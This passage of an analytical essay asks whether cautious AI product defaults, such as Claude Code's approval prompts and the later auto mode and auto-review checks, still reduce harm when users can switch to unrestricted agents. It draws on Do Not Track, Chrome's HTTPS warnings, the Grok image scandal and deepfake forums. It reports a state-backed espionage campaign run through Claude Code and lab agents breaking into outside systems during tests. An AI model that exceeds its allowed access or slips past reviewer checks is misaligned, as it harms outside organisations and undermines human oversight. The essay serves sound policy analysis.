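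The result depends mostly on the first column, the share of people who want software to act unsupervised, which nobody has measured for email. If the share is small, a few million enthusiasts could cancel out most of what a cautious product prevents. If it is a fifth, OpenClaw's users would each have to hand over more than 50 times as much as the average person would have to cancel out the same amount. A gap that large is conceivable in tokens, since VentureBeat reports that people on $20 subscriptions were running agents whose use would have cost hundreds of dollars through the API. But outside agents often sent the same text to the model repeatedly, while Claude Code avoids processing repeated text in full each time, so an agent that uses 50 times the tokens may send far less than 50 times the email.

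## Whether one product's design becomes the norm for others

If rivals copy a cautious company's limits, those limits also affect people who have never used its app. The leakage rate doesn't count this effect. Several makers of coding agents have described how they changed their approval prompts, so these prompts are a good test of whether rivals copy each other's limits.

### Why firms copy each other

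In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) described three processes that make organisations in the same field so similar. In the mimetic process, a firm that is unsure what works copies one that looks successful. In the normative process, people with the same professional training bring the same habits to different employers. In the coercive process, a firm gives in to pressure from a government, a customer or another organisation it depends on.

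A start-up might add an approval prompt to its agent for several reasons. It might copy Claude Code, assuming that Anthropic had a good reason for including one. Its engineers might believe that no program should delete files without asking, whatever Anthropic does. Or a hospital might refuse to buy an agent that never asks. The resulting prompt is the same in each case, so counting the products that have one can't show that they copied a leading product.

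### The approval prompt before 2026's changes

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve individual actions while the agent worked.

The defaults varied in strictness. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls Claude Code's default of manual approval "purposefully conservative". OpenAI's Codex could edit files and run commands without asking if it stayed inside a sandbox, an enclosed area with no network access. It asked before doing anything outside the sandbox. The data company Snowflake also sells an agent, and its *Permission modes* recommends a setting that asks before any action with possible side effects.

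It is unclear which company used the confirmation prompt first. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their prompts but don't say when they introduced them. Cursor makes a popular code editor, and the changelog in its *Run Modes* starts in May 2026, when the company was already withdrawing its strictest setting. Ordinary software also asked people to confirm risky actions long before AI agents existed.

Wang, Li and Tian believe that the companies adopted human approval independently, because experience taught them that it was more reliable than the alternatives. If so, the companies didn't need a leader's example. But Wang, Li and Tian infer this independence from the fact that different companies built the products, and those companies could all try each other's agents, so some may have copied the design.

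### Auto mode and auto-review

Anthropic began to loosen Claude Code's approval system in March 2026. Users were approving 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company worried that people stopped paying attention after approving enough of them. Other users had turned off the permission checks. In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those in the current project without a check, and a second model reviews most other actions before they run. If the second model blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude has to ask the user.

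OpenAI and Cursor soon released similar features, both called auto-review.

| Product | Earlier approval setting | Automatic check | Status of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asked before every file edit and command | Auto mode, 24 March 2026 | Default on Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August |
| Codex | Asked before acting outside the sandbox | Auto-review, late April 2026 | Launched as an alternative to manual approval |
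| Cursor | Offered a mode called Ask Every Time | Auto-review, 29 May 2026 | Default for new users |

Cursor stopped offering Ask Every Time to new users a week before it launched auto-review. New users can still get the same behaviour by choosing another mode and leaving its list of pre-approved actions empty, but few are likely to find this by accident.

These checks removed most of the interruptions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted somebody under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and rejected seven. Codex found a safer route for four of the seven, so people had to answer three questions instead of 720. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with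 Auto-review*, report that only about 7% of chats in Cursor's version interrupt the user at all.

By August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Anthropic's documentation from November lists it as the starting mode on every plan for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code.

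The three companies may have reached the design independently, although the launch of all three features within ten weeks suggests imitation. OpenAI and Cursor gave much the same reason as Anthropic, and each could have noticed in its own product that people were no longer reading the prompts. OpenAI had probably started before Anthropic's announcement, since a month is a short time to build and test such a feature. Professional habit is another possible explanation. Wang, Li and Tian cite a count of 41 research proposals for defending agents, 15 of which used a model to judge whether an action matched the user's wishes. Engineers at all three companies could have taken the idea from that research.

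Pressure from customers and regulators is easiest to see where the old default survived. Anthropic gave its enterprise customers extra time before the switch and lets their administrators turn auto mode off. If an organisation uses Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy, Claude Code still asks the user for approval by default. Some downstream firms have also kept prompts. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform that gives scientists ready-made coding agents. The agents can edit a user's project files freely but need the user's confirmation before they submit a computing job.

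### Whether caution or autonomy spread

All three companies kept the principle that something other than the acting agent should check risky actions, but they made that checker less likely to be a person. Wang, Li and Tian had written that no product on the market trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. By the end of May, three of the five products they named as leading examples let users hand most of those decisions to a model. By mid-August, two of the three, Claude Code and Cursor, handed them to a model by default for at least some users.

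Anthropic argues that the automatic check is the more cautious option. It had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which it had replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Testers in a mock environment have less reason to be careful than developers protecting their own work, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But real developers would have to catch several times as many of the commands as the testers did to match auto mode.

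The change adds a safeguard for people who had bypassed every permission check, but removes one for people who read each prompt carefully. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes. For supporters of differential development who want a person to make each decision, the change is a setback in either case, because it normalises agents that work for hours without a person involved.

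The episode also weakens the case for relying on a cautious leader. If Anthropic had enough influence to spread the approval prompt, it could also spread the prompt's replacement. A company that counts its influence on rivals as a benefit of restraint must also count the harm that influence can do when it loosens its limits.

### Do Not Track

In two older cases, companies that made popular web browsers tried to change how other firms behaved. The first was Do Not Track, a setting that let users signal to websites that they did not want to be tracked. By 2012 every major browser had it, according to the University of Oxford (2020), but very few services ever respected the signal.

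Websites were free to ignore the signal. Fielding and Singer (2019) warn in *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, the final version of the technical specification, that expressing a preference does not mean every recipient will comply. They define how a browser sends the signal but not what a website must do in response. According to The Open University's *Do Not Track, Browser Fingerprinting, and the Global Privacy Control*, Google added the setting to Chrome but never obeyed the signal in its own tracking.

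Microsoft provoked a backlash when it turned Do Not Track on by default for people who chose the express setup in Internet Explorer 10. The specification's authors wanted the signal to reflect a deliberate choice by the user. In September 2012 one of them, Roy Fielding, changed Apache, a widely used program for running websites, to ignore the signal from that browser. The change lasted only a month, but an advertising industry group left the negotiations a year later, and Microsoft reversed its default in 2015, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, closed its working group in January 2019 because, as Jia (2019) put it, "adoption has not proceeded".

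The browsers that offered the setting had nearly the whole market between them, which shows that a large market share is not enough to set a norm. No AI company has a share close to that.

### Chrome's warnings about unencrypted sites

Google had more success with encryption. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a site and its visitor, while the older HTTP leaves it open to eavesdroppers. In September 2016, *Moving towards a more secure web* (Schechter, 2016) announced that from January 2017 Chrome would mark HTTP pages as not secure if they collected passwords or credit card numbers. Chrome extended the label in stages until it covered every HTTP page in 2018.

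By then, 83 of the 100 most popular sites used HTTPS by default, up from 37 at the time of the announcement, according to Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30–45% of page visits in Chrome were encrypted in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020.

The warning cannot be credited with the whole rise from 37 to 83. Encryption was also getting easier, because a service called Let's Encrypt gave away the certificates that sites need. Google has no comparison group of sites without warnings. The rise also happened before Chrome labelled every HTTP page, so site owners may have been responding to the partial warnings, the announced plan, or the free certificates.

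In October 2026, Chrome went further and began asking users for permission before they first open an unencrypted public site. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026). Google could add a prompt because so few sites would trigger it. With its wider switch to auto mode, Anthropic was replacing prompts that had appeared dozens of times in a session. The difference suggests that a norm of asking for approval lasts longer where the agent seldom has to ask.

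### When a large share gives a company influence

A simple inequality describes the difference between the two browser cases. Let *v* be what a website earns from its visitors in a year, *s* the share of visitors who use a particular browser, and *l* the share of those visitors the site loses by not complying. If complying costs *c* a year, the browser gives the site a financial reason to comply when

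*slv* > *c*.

Suppose a site earns $100,000 a year, 60% of its visitors use Chrome, and 5% of those leave when they see the warning. Ignoring the warning costs the site $3,000 a year, while a certificate is free and takes a little work to install. With Do Not Track, the browser loaded the page whether or not the site complied, so *l* was about zero and sites lost almost nothing by ignoring the request, however large *s* was. Complying was also expensive for sites that relied on targeted advertising. Google therefore had an advantage on both sides of the inequality, and the two cases alone can't show which side mattered more.

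Chrome could put pressure on website owners because they needed visitors and it could make those visitors hesitate. A company that adds an approval prompt to its mail assistant usually has no similar way to pressure its rivals. OpenAI loses nothing when Claude asks for approval before sending an email, and may gain customers who find the prompt annoying. OpenAI can still copy the prompt because it thinks Anthropic is right, but it can also ignore it, just as websites could ignore Do Not Track.

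Outside programmers need Anthropic's model, but Anthropic sells it to them whether or not their programs ask for approval, so the design of its own app puts no pressure on them. Anthropic could sell access only to programs that ask for approval, as OpenAI could have done when it reviewed GPT-3 applications. Its influence would then come from the API, regardless of the app's share of users, and would last only while programmers had no equally good supplier.

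Anthropic does pass a cautious default to some of these programmers through its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same harness as Claude Code. If the programmer sets no permission mode, an agent built with a recent version starts in manual mode, and the harness denies any action that needs approval unless the programmer has supplied a rule or code that approves it. The kit therefore starts with a stricter setting than Claude Code itself. The programmer can change this default with one setting, and it doesn't apply to anyone who calls the API directly. Anthropic estimated that humans were involved in up to 73% of outside agents' tool calls, which could reflect defaults like this one or the programmers' own caution.

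Browsers can inherit defaults in the same way. Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025) notes that other browsers already offered similar protection, but Chrome's change could influence browsers built on its underlying code.

An assistant's popularity gives its maker the most influence over companies that want to reach users inside the app. Composio's email connector, for example, works within Claude, where Anthropic controls the approval screen. Anthropic could reject connectors that don't identify which of their tools send or delete things, or it could warn users about them, much as Chrome did with unencrypted sites. The more people used the app, the more a connector's maker would lose by not complying. This pressure wouldn't affect an agent such as OpenClaw, which can reach a mailbox without going through the app.

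## Whether the users who leave are the ones who matter

Agents such as OpenClaw are not bound by an app's limits, and how much this matters depends on who runs them. A cautious app that keeps most of its users prevents most of the trouble if the people running these agents are mostly shopkeepers clearing their inboxes. If they include nearly everyone who wants to defraud strangers, the app prevents very little at the same leakage rate.

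### Harms that add up and harms that need one person

Some harms are small for each person but add up across many people, like the beans in Glover's example. A student who copies answers from a chatbot learns less maths, as the Turkish trial found. An office worker who stops writing her own letters may get worse at it, and a manager who lets software reply for him will occasionally agree to the wrong price. The total harm therefore falls if most people keep reading their drafts.

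Other harms need only one person, such as a criminal who breaks into a hospital's network or a programmer whose badly built agent deletes a company's records. Suppose each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of causing a disaster of this kind. The chance of at least one disaster is then

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The table shows what happens when a limit cuts the number of people running unsupervised agents from 200,000 to 30,000.

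| Chance per person (*p*) | Risk with 200,000 people | Risk with 30,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

When a disaster is very unlikely for any one user, cutting use by 85% cuts the risk by about 85%, much as it would for copied homework. So a leaky limit can still be useful even though one person is enough to cause a disaster. It fails if dangerous users are common, because someone causes a disaster anyway, or if the dangerous users are the ones who leave.

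### 15% of the users and 90% of the harm

Suppose the 30,000 people who leave the drafting assistant would have caused 90% of the expected harm, and they use their new agents exactly as they would have used the assistant. Unsupervised use then falls by 85%, but expected harm falls by only 10%. In the next table, only the share of harm from the people who leave changes.

| Share of harm from the 15% who leave | Fall in use | Fall in harm |
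|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 10% |
| 15% (harm spread evenly) | 85% | 85% |
| 10% | 85% | 90% |

For the 15% to account for 90% of the harm, each person who leaves must be about 51 times as dangerous as each person who stays. That is plausible for fraud or hacking, which most people never attempt, but much less so for careless email. With over-reliance, the people who stay might be more vulnerable, since someone who can set up an outside agent may know more about how agents fail.

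A limit can also backfire more easily when harm is concentrated. If the people who leave cause 90% of the harm, and they cause 12% more with their new agents than they would have in the original product, total harm rises slightly even though use has fallen sharply. A company that measures only how many people still use its approval prompt would miss this.

### The unilateralist's curse

The people who cause the harm don't have to be malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take an action that would affect all the others, and has to judge whether it would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own judgement, the action goes ahead whenever even one favours it, which is more often than it should. Armstrong (2016), in *Response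 to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose that 20 developers could release an unrestricted agent that would do more harm than good, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it would be beneficial. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. With 100 developers it is over 99%. If one careful company drops out of the original 20, the chance falls only to 62%.

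This is the best argument for worrying about a few people even when most users are careful. It is also a reason to put limits in the API or the model. Getting the chance below 10% would require stopping 18 of the 20 programmers from building the agent. A company can't do that by changing its own app, but a developer that controls access to the model might be able to.

The calculation assumes that the programmers make their mistakes independently. But they read the same research and try each other's products, so they will often make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, the chance of a release would be 5% no matter how many programmers there were.

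Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, by their own admission, the historical record does not support the principle. The objection has some force for ordinary inventions, where other people can usually correct a mistake, but less for actions that could cause irreversible harm.

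The curse also applies poorly to automatic email, because agents that can send it already exist and the harm depends on how many people use them.

The builder of a small wrapper can cause harm through ignorance. According to Business Today's *Banned but booming* (2026), investigators looking for "nudify" apps, which make people in photographs appear undressed, found a general chat and photo-editing app, built on xAI's model Grok, that produced manipulated images on request. The developer claimed not to have known that the app could produce such extreme results, and then tightened its moderation and raised its age rating from 16 to 18.

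### Grok on X

A few months earlier, Grok had caused a much larger scandal through one of xAI's own products, the social network X. Users there could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and the account would post the result publicly. People who wanted sexualised images of others could already get them elsewhere. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading nudify websites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025.

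Adding the capability to a mass product seems to have made a large difference, which suggests that not everyone who wanted such images was already using those websites. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimate that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also counted sexualised images of men and children, put the total at just over three million. The surge began when Musk posted a picture of himself that Grok had altered.

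Comparisons with the niche websites are less certain. Genevieve Oh, a researcher quoted in The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour from Grok's account over one day. The other top five websites averaged 79 an hour, which could mean 79 each or 79 in total. Grok produced about 17 times as many as all five together on the first reading, and about 85 times as many on the second.

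But nudify websites can also make images that nobody posts, which an outside count would probably miss. The ten websites in Indicator's figures averaged about 13,000 visits an hour. If half of those visits produced an image, the websites were making about as many images as Grok. So there is strong evidence that Grok greatly increased the number of public images, but weaker evidence that it increased the total by close to 17 times.

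AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) notes that simple requests were enough to get altered photographs from Grok, so users did not need technical skill. Each altered photograph could hurt the person in it, no matter who had requested it, so the total harm grew with the number of images. A limit that deterred only casual users could therefore have prevented a great deal of harm.

### One restricted surface and two open ones

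X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January. According to AI Forensics, verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and made virtually all of them afterwards. If they kept making images at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. Conger and her co-authors confirm that the number fell significantly, but don't give a figure.

X then barred everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. According to DW, the company said it blocked such images in places where they were illegal. AI Forensics had found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images it sampled in late December, but in fewer than 10% by 13–14 January. Given the estimated 78% fall in volume, the number of images showing people in minimal clothing would have dropped from 53 to about two for every 100 images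 Grok made before. The estimate is rough, but the limits clearly had a large effect on X.

The restrictions did not apply to Grok's standalone app or website. After the first restriction, people could still make images in the app without paying, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). AI Forensics found that the app and website could produce far more explicit material than Grok's account on X, and that people could still make sexualised images of others on 20 January.

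This is close to the situation the wrapper argument describes, except that xAI itself offered the unrestricted alternative, so users didn't need a wrapper. Nobody seems to have published how many images people made in the app and on the website before and after the change, so outsiders can't calculate a leakage rate. Even equal numbers wouldn't mean equal harm, because the images in the app were more explicit, but X had posted its images publicly, often in reply to the person in the photograph.

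The European Union later banned AI nudification tools, a broader limit that took effect in early December 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) questions whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced its existing ones more vigorously. X had never mentioned Grok as a risk in its reports on the risks of its service.

### Committed users on other forums

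People who were already committed to making such images behaved differently from Grok's users. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened after a leading deepfake website closed in May 2025. The US House of Representatives had passed a bill against publishing such images a week earlier, so the study measures the combined effect of both events.

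The researchers collected weekly activity on three other forums. For each, they used a combination of other kinds of sexual content to estimate how the deepfake sections would have grown without the closure and the bill. After both events, one forum received about 737 more deepfake posts a week than expected, and 111 more new contributors. A section of 4chan where people request images received about 3,294 more posts a week than expected. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that section, 86% asked for deepfakes.

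These results suggest that committed users moved, but the increase is too large for their move to explain all of it. The closed website had hosted about 48,700 posts over seven years, an average of roughly 130 a week. Better image generators could also explain some of the growth, because they would increase deepfakes without increasing the other content used for comparison. On one forum the rise began before the House vote, and on another some categories showed no significant change. The researchers did not count people who gave up when the website closed.

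One committed user seems to have regarded the crowd on X as a threat. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* quotes a man who complained that too many people were using Grok publicly and would ruin it, and that they should have kept to private groups.

### Attackers who stayed, and agents still in testing

The most dangerous users may stay, contrary to what the harm-weighted example assumes. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had built their own system to direct the work, but they still ran Claude through Claude Code.

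An approval prompt would have done little to stop the attackers, because they would have been the ones approving each step. Removing Claude Code's ability to work for long periods might have slowed them down, but they could have moved to another harness. Anthropic could detect the campaign and ban the accounts because the attackers were using its service, which supports Gomes's warning about pushing people where nobody can watch them. For harms like this, a company may do better to focus on detection.

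Other incidents involved no customers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had got into outside organisations' systems during security tests that the laboratories had set up. Leaving a send button out of ChatGPT or Claude could not have prevented this, and neither could a rule for API customers. The relevant limits were on the test environments, such as what the agents could reach over a network. These incidents don't support either side in the dispute over leakage, but they show that some of the most serious risks arise before a model reaches any user.

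### Whether ordinary demand helps the few

Supporters of cautious products can reply that dangerous users depend partly on ordinary ones. When millions of people want software that acts without asking, companies have more reason to build it, and programmers write connectors for it. A fraudster can then use tools that he could never have paid to develop. If most people get used to reading what an assistant has drafted, the market for those tools grows more slowly.

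The nudify websites give this reply some support. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that the websites it tracked had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. More than 5.7 million visits to nudify sites and apps came from mainstream social media. Indicator counted more than 25,000 advertisements for such tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, and reports that technology companies often earned money by providing services to the websites. Casual visitors help to pay for a business that also serves abusers who would have sought out these tools anyway.

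But a state-sponsored espionage group doesn't need a consumer market, and developers would have reason to improve their agents for paying programmers even if nobody wanted automatic email. Popularity can also bring restrictions. Nudify websites had been operating for some time, but Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations into Grok's images within weeks of their surge on X.

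The reply is also much stronger for a large product than for a small one. If the 170,000 people who stay with the drafting assistant had all taken up agents instead, they would have added less than 6% to OpenClaw's reported monthly users. A limit that deterred even one in twenty ChatGPT users would have had a far larger effect.
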